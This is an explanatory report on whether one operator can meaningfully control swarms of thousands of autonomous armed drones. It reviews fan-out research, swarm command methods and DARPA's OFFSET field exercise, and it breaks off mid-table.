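# Meaningful human control when one operator supervises thousands of autonomous weapons

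## Background: from one operator per drone to one operator per swarm

Meaningful human control is a standard of human involvement that many states and campaigners want the law to require whenever a weapon uses force. They disagree about what counts as meaningful, and some governments avoid the phrase.

The disagreement is harder to settle when one person supervises many weapons. Armed forces are building software that lets one person direct a group of armed drones, ground vehicles or boats, and some developers are aiming for thousands at a time. Nobody can watch thousands of machines or judge their strikes one by one. Human control of such a force would have to work some other way, for instance through the orders people give and the limits they set before launch.

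### Why armed forces want fewer people per drone

*Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026) reports that even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it follows a preprogrammed path. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the US military, argues that even one operator per aircraft limits how many drones a force can use and slows their deployment (DroneLife, 2026).

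Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front line in 2025, and each soldier flies one at a time. American commanders cannot spare the troops to do the same, according to Defense One (2026), and the Pentagon is now running a competition for "orchestrator" software that would assign tasks to whole fleets. An industry insider also says in Briefly's *Robotics industry insider says the future is one soldier backed by AI* that "you can scale drone manufacturing much more than you can pilots."

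A remotely piloted drone also depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, while a drone that flies itself needs the link less. Shield AI, an American company, built its Hivemind software for places where satellite navigation fails and a person cannot keep reliable contact with the aircraft, according to Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), who claimed on Chinese state television in 2026 that their drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal". This capability poses a problem for human control, because an operator would need that same signal to call off a strike.

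Weight of numbers is another reason to build swarms. DIU aims to "overwhelm the adversary with unmanned mass", according to its *Autonomous Warfare*. *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus* (Hauschild, 2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of the CIA, told the British House of Lords in September 2026 that defenders can bring down 90 per cent of today's drones but have "no defence" against swarms. His claim about swarms is a forecast, since no defender is known to have faced a large one. Large numbers of drones may well help even without much coordination. In March 2026 Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, which reportedly hit targets up to 20 km deep and allowed Ukrainian troops to advance quickly. It is unclear whether the strikes involved any swarm software.

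### Terms

A unit is one drone, vehicle or boat in a group. A swarm is many units that coordinate with one another and that a person tasks as a group. Armed forces mostly use "swarm" in this broad sense. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), for example, describes swarms as "large groups of drones working together".

Some engineers define a swarm more strictly. In *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, Bates and Quick (2025) use the word only for units that keep a shared picture of the situation and decide jointly what to do next, with no central controller, even while an enemy jams their links to headquarters. They imagine two sides with 500 drones each. On the Blue side, a single operator runs all 500 through pre-scripted formations, and each drone picks a nearby enemy. The Red drones divide the targets among themselves, one drone to each, and adapt together to surprises. Only Red has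 a swarm in their sense, and in August 2025 they had seen no evidence of one anywhere. Bates runs a company that sells the kind of software they recommend, and so has a stake in the definition. They consider Blue's central control a weakness because it is a single point of failure, but it is also where a human can most easily intervene.

The operator is the person at the controls of the swarm. The commander is the person with authority to order the attack, who may also be the operator. A strike is one use of force by one or more units against one target. "Attack" is a legal term for an act of violence against an adversary, and one attack may include many strikes.

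An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. There are two common ways to keep a person involved in each strike. Under approval, often called "in the loop", a human must approve the strike before it happens. Under veto, often called "on the loop", the strike goes ahead unless a human stops it. People don't always use the loop phrases consistently. A Pentagon official told Katrina Manson of Bloomberg that humans in recent swarm trials were "on the loop", and explained that the software can find and engage a target autonomously but a human commander confirms the choice (her article is available in Ukrainian as InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026)). If the commander has to confirm before the drone strikes, the official was describing approval.

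International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already binds anyone who plans or orders an attack. The duty of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify targets and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. In 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a further rule in international law banning machines that can take human lives at their own discretion without human control, InternetUA reports.

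### How many drones one person has run

Swarms used in combat have been small. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, reportedly had its first success with three drones under one operator, who used a scout to find a target that two bombers then engaged automatically. Ukrainian troops have used Swarmer's software more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Cipher Brief. Swarmer says it has tested up to 25. Another Ukrainian system, Pasika, sends drones to a chosen area, where they circle until the operator identifies targets and tells them to strike.

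The United States held its first swarm test with live explosives in January 2026 at Camp Blanding, a National Guard base in Florida. One operator commanded drones of three types, which hit inflatable tanks almost simultaneously, an official told DefenseScoop (2026).

Larger groups have flown in trials, though some public accounts establish more than others. Janes reported that a British test in April 2026 used eight drones, and that the developer plans for software to control the swarm while humans decide on lethal force. Auterion, an American company that makes software for drones, told Biggs that it had demonstrated 22 drones with the US Marine Corps. *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием* (Karpenko, 2026), published by the Russian news site Vesti, summarises a wider survey from The Times in August 2026. According to this summary, at least six European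 companies had tested control of 18 drones by one person, and American contractors had demonstrated autonomous networks of more than 100. Karpenko does not mention how many people ran those networks, so the second figure shows only their size.

Chinese claims are higher. CETC claims 96 drones per person. In January 2026, state television showed a test by the National University of Defense Technology and said one soldier could control more than 200 (Asia Society, 2026). Both figures come from broadcasts meant to impress, and neither is evidence that one person directed strikes by that many armed drones.

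The highest military figure comes from the United States, where a vendor demonstrated on 7 May 2026, at a range in Kansas, that a single ground-control operator could coordinate "up to 1,000" drones of the smallest military class, according to Air National Guard's *184th Wing Point Defense Battle Lab tests autonomous drone swarms* (2026). The figure describes the system's capacity, and fewer drones may have flown that day. The swarm was meant to imitate enemy drones so that American forces could practise defending against them.

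There are also plans for larger swarms. The Pentagon is working on a "swarm of swarms" of up to 500 drones, according to The Times. TWZ's *Drone Swarms Packed Into Unassuming Containers Sought By DARPA* reported that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has asked industry for ideas on containers that could launch, recover and support networked swarms of the same size. Ark Robotics is developing a system for one operator to manage thousands of drones and ground robots, according to Briefly. The head of Autonomous Teaming, a German company, told The Times that formations of thousands could be the next stage, and that there might one day be formations of 10,000 fully autonomous drones.

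No public source documents an armed swarm of thousands under one operator, in combat or in a test. The clearest armed examples, from combat in Ukraine, involve fewer than ten drones. Secret programmes may be further along, but BAE Systems' *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026) describes swarms as "a long way from being deployed in reality". *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* reports that some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks that drones use to share data are hard to scale up.

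On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial operating capability. Creating a command of this rank requires an act of Congress, but the memo's two signatories say Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not legislate.

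### Thousands on a script, five on a tank

Companies can already fly thousands of drones together, at least for entertainment. On 3 February 2026, the Chinese company EHang flew 22,580 drones from a single computer in Hefei, and only about 25 failed to lift off (DroneXL, 2026). On 20 May, three other Chinese companies flew 33,615 at once in Sichuan, according to Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* (2026). A larger record of 71,207, set in Texas, counts flights over three days. The largest single formation there described in *How a spectacular aerial show brought Chinese drone tech to the fore* (Li, 2026) had 10,183 drones.

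One person at one computer can start such a show because nothing has to be decided after it begins. Each drone follows a programmed flight path, as TechRadar's *China smashes drone display world record* explains about an earlier display of 15,947 drones. The operator doesn't need to watch any particular drone, and when 25 stayed on the ground in Hefei, the display lost only a few points of light. We can therefore learn a good deal from light shows about launching and spacing drones, but very little about controlling weapons, where targets move and mistakes can kill people.

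Bloomberg described a demonstration by Auterion in August 2026 that used only five drones, with a person making the important decisions. Manson watched it on a farm in Maryland, where the target was a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator zoomed in on the lead drone's camera feed and chose five patches of pixels on the tank, one for each drone, then flipped up a red safety cover and pressed a button. The drones steered themselves over the last 200 metres, each locked on to its own patch, and would have followed the tank if it had moved. They hit its side one after another, carrying chalk charges instead of explosives.

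The operator set off five impacts with one button, but had seen the tank and picked every aim point on it. The drones did not select their target, so they were not autonomous weapons under the usual definition. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Manson that drones in Ukraine have made hundreds of strikes with software that helps identify the target. He said a human commander still checks each target before the strike, although the technology could already work without this check.

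Human review has caught targeting errors at least once. In a Pentagon trial in June 2026, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups, which were civilian vehicles parked outside the area of operations. The human commanders rejected the targets. A defence official suspected that the error came from the software's earlier training, in which it had learned to spot white Toyota Hilux trucks in the desert.

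### The 2,000-drone case

In this invented case, one operator launches 2,000 armed drones for one hour over a 20 km by 20 km area that contains a town. The order is to destroy the armoured vehicles of an enemy brigade, and the planners expect about 300 strikes.

That comes to five drones per square kilometre and, on average, one strike every twelve seconds. There are far fewer strikes than drones because several drones may join in one strike, while others search, relay radio traffic or are shot down. Some of the brigade's vehicles are in open country and others are in the town, close to civilian traffic, and any of them may move during the hour. At launch the operator does not know where most of them are, so he or she cannot mark 300 aim points in advance, as the operator in Maryland marked five, and the software will have to find the vehicles. The scenario leaves open whether the operator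 then approves each strike, can only veto it, or does neither, and whether the radio link will last the hour.

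## How many units one person can attend to

Engineers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can run at an acceptable level of performance. They estimate it from how long the operator must spend on a robot each time it needs attention, and how long the robot then performs acceptably without attention. In the 2,000-drone case, the estimate helps to show how much of the swarm an operator could attend to, but it is a weaker guide to how much of it he or she controls.

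### The fan-out equation

Olsen and Goodrich set out the equation in 2003 in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They imagine a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the user gives it and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. Its effectiveness at any moment is how fast it approaches its target. After each instruction, its average effectiveness stays high for a while, then falls as the robot drifts off course or gets stuck. The user sets a minimum acceptable level, and the neglect time (NT) is how long the robot takes to drop below it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user must then spend to get the robot working properly again.

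A full cycle therefore lasts IT + NT, and the robot takes up the user's attention for IT of it. The share of attention that one robot demands is

IT / (IT + NT)

If a robot needs 10 seconds of attention and then runs for 90, it takes a tenth of the user's time, so the user could run ten such robots by turning to each in succession. Fan-out is the inverse of the share:

Fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

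An ordinary car has almost no neglect time, which is why a driver can manage only one.

Designers can raise fan-out by making robots more independent or quicker to instruct, but improving one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might run by itself for a long time, but the user might spend even longer writing the orders. They also note that a slower robot has a longer neglect time simply because it takes longer to reach the next tree.

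Interaction time includes choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and turning the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich expected choosing and understanding to take longer as the number of robots grew, and thought the effort of understanding each new situation was probably the largest limit on fan-out "regardless of robot capability". If they are right, an interaction time measured with four robots is too short for forty, and the equation will overestimate fan-out. Researchers still use fan-out for drone fleets, according to *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for supervising them.

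### Waiting and losing track

The equation also assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. In practice two robots may need help at once, and one has to wait. A robot may wait longer still if the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added a wait time (WT):

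Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

They tested the change on 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated armed drones on a mission to destroy air defences, in two half-hour sessions. One session contained seven events that forced a change of plan, and the other contained thirteen. Each person used one of four planning aids, which ranged from a table of text to software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

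Most of the waiting (63 per cent in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one) happened because the operator had lost track of a drone that needed help. Once Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, predicted fan-out in the harder session fell by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the planning aid. It fell by 36 per cent even with the aid that fired by itself. Another aid, which highlighted busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them, backfired because its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones. Only three people used each aid, so the percentages are rough, but operators often lost track even with only four drones.

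Cummings and Mitchell also describe a switching cost, the time an operator needs to reorient after moving from one drone to another. They could not measure it separately because mouse clicks showed when an operator had selected a drone, but not when the operator had understood its situation.

One remedy is for robots to alert the operator when they need attention. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, report experiments in which people supervising simulated search-and-rescue robots performed better when the robots reported their own faults. However, people did worse when the display showed one request at a time, in order of arrival, than when it showed the whole queue. Directing them to the quickest repair first worked at least as well as either display. *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, a later analysis by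 Lewis, Chien and colleagues, examines experiments in which such guidance did not improve performance. The guidance recommended a demonstrably better choice of robot, but people had difficulty following it in the form they received it.

### Where the figures of 12 and 16 come from

People often quote 12 to 16 as the number of vehicles that one person can supervise. The 12 comes from an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel each monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets, while also doing secondary tasks. Performance declined at 16 missiles, where participants did significantly worse on three measures and were less aware of the situation. The US Defense Intelligence Agency paper *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* gives 16 as a limit for simple tasks, drawing on air traffic control and the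 remote piloting of several vehicles.

The people supervising the missiles had little to do except choose the target, because the missiles flew their own routes at high speed and could not come back. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) compared this result with other studies and found that one person could attend to more units as software took over more of the work. The table gives some of the results.

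| What one person supervised | Who handled navigation | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone, with no aids | The operator | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Software, with the operator's approval | 2 |
| Combat drones that proposed their own plans | Software, with the operator's approval | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Software, with the operator's approval | 5 |
| Munitions searching a wide area | Software alone | 8 |
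| Airliners under air traffic control | Software, subject to a veto | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Software alone | 12 |

All the drone and missile results come from simulations, and the figure for searching munitions was based on assumed abilities that no such weapon yet had in 2007. Control also meant different things in different studies. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as theoretical maximums and note that researchers generally relied on expert observers to judge whether an operator was coping.

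Other estimates fall in or below the same range. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a military swarm system, gives 8 to 12 robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier search task, run by Olsen and a colleague, in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight. Its own experiments found no such plateau for some tasks, so the limit depends heavily on the task. The number may be lower with real robots. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), an operator who had just run a search mission put the limit at four robots in half an hour.

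Past a certain point, extra robots can do harm. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had 12 people control teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots, with eight minutes to bring objects out of a maze. When a robot reached an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something on camera. Any robot still in the maze at the end was lost. People collected more objects with larger teams, up to six robots, but they also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. As the team grew, they were less likely to choose the robot that most needed help. On balance, they did best with between four and six robots.

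None of the four published methods that Crandall and Cummings then tested, including both versions of the equation, consistently predicted this result from the data. The original equation gave higher fan-outs with data from larger teams, because neglect time had risen with team size even though the robots were equally capable in every session. When people had only two robots, they kept interfering, which ended the neglect time early. With eight, they left them alone for longer, partly because they were busy and partly because they had sent the robots deeper into the maze.

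### Robot ability and human habit

Neglect time therefore depends on the operator as well as the robot. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that older models overestimate fan-out for this reason. They replace neglect time with two quantities: how long a robot can operate by itself, and how long the human thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, which they call potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below this limit as the gap between the robot's ability and the human's estimate grows.

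A made-up example shows the harm in trusting robots too little or too much. Suppose a robot can run for 90 seconds on its own and then needs 10 seconds of attention, which gives a potential fan-out of ten. An operator who distrusts the robots and returns to each after 40 seconds can handle only five. An operator who trusts them too much and returns after 190 seconds can handle twenty, but each is idle half the time, so only about ten are working at any moment. The original equation, using the robot's 90 seconds as the neglect time, gives a fan-out of ten for both operators, twice what the first one achieves.

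When Perkins and colleagues tested their model, the two most widely used older models both overestimated fan-out, as the team had predicted. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports three experiments in which the new model was significantly more accurate. He concludes that scale depends on how well the operator's habits of attention match what the robots can do, and that more autonomy alone is not enough. An operator who has never flown a swarm of 2,000 will have little basis for matching their attention to what it can do.

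### One hour with 2,000 drones

Suppose that a look at one drone in the 2,000-drone case takes ten seconds, which is not generous, since the operator would have to open the camera feed, work out what the drone is doing and decide whether to intervene. A fan-out of 2,000 then requires a neglect time of 1,999 × 10 seconds, or about 5.6 hours, but the mission lasts one hour. If each drone also had to wait ten seconds on average for the operator, the version of the equation with wait times would require 11.1 hours.

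In one hour the operator can look at 360 drones once each, which leaves 1,640 unseen. This assumes the operator works without pause. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, and an operator who stayed at that limit could look at only 252 drones. Dividing the full hour equally among all 2,000 drones would give each one 1.8 seconds, which is barely enough to take in a picture.

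Six operators could look at every drone once in an hour, but this would be of little use because most drones would not have found anything when their turn came. It would make more sense to look only at drones that are about to strike, although the planners expect one every twelve seconds on average.

The operator could also watch the whole swarm on a map instead of looking at each weapon individually. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how well people keep track of a swarm this way. In two online studies, they showed 34 participants seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. The swarms had between 4 and 20 drones in the first study and between 8 and 24 in the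 second.

Hunt and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when a swarm changes size from one clip to the next. When it grew by a few drones, people generally found the new size no harder, and sometimes easier, than if they had watched that number all along. When it shrank by a few, their workload tended to stay higher than the new size warranted. Both effects faded when the change was larger, and from about eight drones upwards, accuracy began to fall after an increase and improve after a decrease. The effects were modest, and several participants said big jumps startled them.

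An armed swarm under fire would probably shrink gradually as the enemy shot drones down. If the finding holds for thousands of drones, losing some would relieve the operator less than one might expect. But nobody in the study watched more than 24. A computer can also easily report that a drone has disappeared, and Hunt and colleagues say software can do most monitoring of this kind. They expect operators to spend more of their time giving the swarm tasks and dealing with new problems.

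### Commands that reach every drone at once

How well this works at 2,000 drones depends on how the effort of commanding them grows with their number. Michael Lewis of the University of Pittsburgh and Katia Sycara of Carnegie Mellon University classify an operator's tasks this way, using computer scientists' notation for algorithms. An O(1) task takes the same effort however many robots there are, such as drawing a search area on a map, because one drawing can direct any number of them. An O(n) task takes effort in proportion to the number of robots, such as setting a separate route for each.

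For O(>n) tasks, the operator's effort grows faster than the number of robots because the robots depend on one another. Sycara and Lewis describe two robots pushing a box. When one pushes its corner forward, the operator has to straighten the box with the other, and then the first needs attention again. Timing several drones' routes by hand so that they attack together is a similar task. Sycara and Lewis consider such work extremely difficult even with a few robots, so software has to coordinate a large swarm.

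The fan-out equation was built for O(n) work and gives odd results when one command goes to the whole group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* points out that such a command greatly reduces the interaction time per robot. If an operator takes ten seconds to order all 2,000 drones to search for armoured vehicles, the interaction time is five thousandths of a second per drone. A fan-out of 2,000 then requires a neglect time of only about ten seconds, which the operator can meet without looking at any of the drones.

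Group commands could let one person direct far more than 12 or 16 units. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* describes research in which one person supervised more than 100. One drawback, according to Sycara and Lewis, is that robots that coordinate through simple built-in rules are hard to influence once they are running, because designers have largely fixed their behaviour in advance. Perkins also found that commanding robots in groups made it harder for the operator to observe and direct any one of them.

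Sycara and Lewis classify approving targets as an O(n) task. In the 2,000-drone case, ordering the search would take no longer with 4,000 drones. But if the brigade had twice as many vehicles, the operator would have twice as many to check, however much the software simplified command of the drones.

### Neglect time for an armed drone

A robot with a long neglect time can perform for long periods without help, but this does not establish how long an operator may rightly leave an armed robot alone.

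The difference comes from what engineers measure. Olsen and Goodrich leave the measure of effectiveness open, but for an assault they suggest targets destroyed and losses taken. Suppose a drone mistakes a farm truck for an armoured vehicle. It may still be flying well, finding "targets" and hitting them, so by its own software's count it is as effective as ever and its neglect time has not run out. The software that proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups in the Pentagon's June trial made this kind of error. Calls for help would not solve the problem either, because a drone can report only the faults its software detects.

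Olsen and Goodrich noticed a harmless version of this with their simple robot, which could be approaching its target quickly while driving into a dead end. Users often noticed the problem before the robot detected it, and they intervened early, but in the 2,000-drone case usually nobody would be watching.

Engineers could respond by building civilian harm into the measure. Neglect time would then end when the risk of a wrongful strike rose above some limit, even if the drone was working properly. This would be a better measure for weapons, and tests might supply estimates for some kinds of terrain and target. But someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and no experiment on operators' attention can settle that. Neglect time would also change from place to place and from minute to minute. Suppose two identical drones can both search for the full hour without help. If one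 is over open country where only the brigade is moving, the commander may have good reason to leave it alone for the hour. If the other is over a street in the town, a bus could pull up beside its target within seconds.

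## Commanding the swarm as one thing

An operator who has no time to look at each of 2,000 drones can still command them as a group by choosing a preprogrammed tactic, changing the settings that govern how the drones move, steering a few leaders that the rest follow, or marking areas on a map. All four methods leave many decisions to software, and it matters which ones when the drones carry weapons.

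### Four ways to direct a group

Julie Adams, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, compares prepared tactics to the plays that a quarterback calls in American football. In the university's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, she explains that the operator selects a play, makes small adjustments and sends it to many vehicles at once. The operator decides what to do and where, such as watching a particular building, and software can decide which vehicles go and how they get there. But a menu of tactics contains only what its designers thought of. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2022) criticise some earlier field systems for limiting operators to a fixed "playbook".

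Changing settings gives the operator a looser kind of control. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, had people steer 40 simulated robots as a flock. The operator chose a direction and could switch on a spacing rule, which pushed robots apart if they were within 1.5 metres of each other and drew them together if they were more than 3 metres apart. Each robot's path depended on the rule and on its neighbours. In an armed swarm, the minimum confidence level the software must reach before it attacks would be a similar setting, and one change to it would affect every drone.

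An operator can also steer one or a few leader robots while software on the others decides how to follow. This allows precise control but takes a lot of attention and may not suit large swarms, according to Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*. Meyer and colleagues add that a swarm can lose its leaders to a failed radio or broken hardware. An enemy who identified the leaders would presumably shoot at them first.

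Meyer and colleagues prefer to have the operator mark areas on a touchscreen, in blue where the swarm should search and in green where it must not go. Every robot receives the whole drawing and plans its own path, accounting for where the others have been, so that the swarm spends the most time in the areas the operator considers most important. The drawing applies until the operator changes it, and if some robots fail, the rest cover for them. Meyer and colleagues tested the method with up to 50 robots in a simulator and with a smaller team outdoors. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version, which used a tablet the operator could feel as well as see.

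Designers can combine these methods. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a virtual-reality system in which the operator changes both the robots' settings and a map of where they should concentrate. The methods can also be easy to learn. In *Freehand Sketching for End-User Programming of Robot Swarms* (2026), 20 people drew 42 formations, and the software arranged real robots into all of them. The participants gave the system an average usability score of 84, well above the usual benchmark of 68, though they chose what to draw and had no set task.

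A group can carry out an order while many of its members fail to. Wattearachchi and colleagues asked 31 people to guide 20 simulated robots to a target by marking hazards on a tablet and swiping to push robots along. At least one robot got closer to the target in 98 per cent of the tasks, but more than half of the robots reached it in about 67 per cent. Partial success may be good enough for a search, because one robot can find the target for all of them, but it is a poor standard for weapons, because a single drone that strays from the order can kill someone.

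In the 2,000-drone case, the operator could shade a hospital green to keep drones from flying over it, but would need a separate rule to stop them from firing into it from outside. Software would still determine which objects in the search area were armoured vehicles.

### The OFFSET exercise

The best evidence that one person can direct a large group in the field comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that ran six exercises at US military training sites. Oregon State University's statement that one person can supervise more than 100 robots is based on this programme. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe their team's performance in the last exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, and conclude that the answer is yes.

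The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, worked in an upstairs room with no view of the vehicles. A virtual-reality headset showed the town as a three-dimensional model on a table, and the operator could turn, enlarge or move the model with hand controllers. Symbols showed each vehicle's type, equipment, battery level and current task. To search a building from the outside, the operator pointed at it and chose a tactic called "Surveil". A central program, the dispatcher, then picked nearby vehicles with the right equipment and sent them instructions, and the vehicles planned their own routes. The operator could pick the vehicles by hand instead, but this took longer.

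Much of the work followed a mission plan the team wrote beforehand and could test in simulation. Typically the vehicles scouted the town, used what they learned to find a high-value target, and then secured it. The operator released each part of the plan by pressing a virtual red button with a raised cover. The plan was hard to change from inside the headset, so the operator responded to surprises by issuing new tactics.

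The team's swarms at this exercise included up to 139 aircraft, 44 ground vehicles and 100 virtual vehicles, which existed only in the software, but operators could command them like the physical ones. The team used between 81 and 93 physical vehicles on the main days of data collection, although the breakdown for the day with 93 adds up to only 86. The largest physical swarm in the list of shifts had 140 vehicles, and two operators shared it.

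The busiest launch with a single operator came on 16 November, when the team wanted to impress visitors by sending out everything at once. It had 91 physical vehicles ready, and 74 of them set off during the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team later added 30 virtual vehicles, bringing the operator's total to 103 over a two-hour shift, though these were not necessarily all moving at once.

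Adams and colleagues studied whether the work would overwhelm the operator. They recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and software used the data to estimate workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in the overload range, which is 3.1 per cent (reported as 3.2 in the paper). The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds on 17 November, while the operator was trying to send orders to virtual vehicles through a system that kept failing.

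Workload varied more than the average suggests. During the 35 minutes when visitors were present, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload, compared with about 5 per cent for the rest of that shift. About a sixth of all the estimates come from a rainy day when the team stayed in a hotel conference room and used only virtual vehicles.

### Tags instead of targets

Only two people served as operators, and both had helped develop the system. They had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. A soldier with a few days' training might find the work much harder.

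The workload estimates also leave out much of the visual effort. The headset had no eye tracker and no room for one, so Adams and colleagues took visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. They used the model's average throughout, so the estimates could not show when an operator had too much to look at. One of the two operators considered vision the largest part of the workload. However, stress seems to have raised the estimates of physical effort, so some of the recorded overload may not have been real.

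Other members of the team helped the operator by watching for danger, swapping batteries and walking through the launch area with a device that "revived" drones the simulated enemy had disabled. A colleague sometimes told the operator which tactics to issue. The exercise shows that one person can run the controls, but not that a swarm of this size needs only one person or that the same person can make all the tactical decisions.

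For weapons, the most serious limit is how the vehicles identified targets. DARPA put printed tags around the town to stand for enemies, civilians, explosives and other objects. A vehicle's camera read the number on a tag, and software looked up what it stood for in a table. A correct reading was enough to identify the object, so nobody had to decide whether a man was holding a rifle or a shovel. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognising real objects might produce more errors and increase the operator's workload.

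They also considered giving the operator live video. In earlier OFFSET exercises, it had been of little use outdoors because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Vehicles inside buildings could not send video at all. But an operator who had to check a target before a strike would need live video.

Adams and colleagues argue that the study's realism justifies its compromises. A team member had to operate the swarm because the technology was unfinished, the swarm was expensive and an accident could injure people. The tags let the teams concentrate on increasing the number of vehicles. In return, the researchers could study an operator coping with wind, failing radios and days that averaged 13.5 hours at the site, which a laboratory study would not have included. The workload estimates also rose when the operator had more to do, as they should. In her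 interview, Adams calls the results "the first step" towards showing that such systems are viable.

The argument is persuasive about directing a swarm. Two expert operators are enough to show that the job is possible, and the realistic faults they dealt with make the result more convincing. But the result doesn't show whether operators can judge ambiguous targets, because these two had none to judge.

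Group control also broke down at times during the exercise. When physical and virtual vehicles were mixed, the dispatcher could assign either kind to a tactic, so one operator had to pick out the virtual drones by hand. The operator knew that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area and described feeling "red lined". Group commands are supposed to avoid this vehicle-by-vehicle work. The same operator said "We were flying blind" about another occasion, when the display was at least half a minute out of date.

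On 17 November, in gusts of 28 miles an hour, drones of one older model began to fall almost as soon as the operator launched the plan. The display was not receiving their positions, and the operator could not start recalling them until about six minutes after the launch. In the 2,000-drone case, about 30 strikes could take place in six minutes.

### When stepping in makes things worse

Launching many vehicles together often caused jams over the launch area at Fort Campbell. The operator normally waited for the vehicles to find their own way out. With visitors watching on 16 November, the operator issued orders to clear the jams sooner, and the operator's estimated workload rose into the overload range. Adams and colleagues did not test whether waiting would have cleared the jams faster.

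Walker and colleagues had already studied a more general form of this problem. They use the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of leaving a swarm alone after an order so that it can settle before the next one. The fan-out equation assumes that performance falls while the operator is away, but a swarm's performance may improve before it falls.

Their 40 simulated robots needed time to line up because each one misjudged the direction the operator gave. Every two seconds, a robot compared its direction with those of its neighbours and adjusted it towards the average, until connected robots were all heading the same way. A new order brought back the errors, and the robots had to start again. If the operator gave orders too often, the swarm tended to break into smaller groups. Switching on the spacing rule too early also made it harder for the robots to settle on a common direction, because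 they were moving to keep their distance.

The 21 participants guided the robots around a simulated field to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so keeping the swarm together helped. Each person did the task three times: with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

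| Condition | Direction orders given | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 18.9 |

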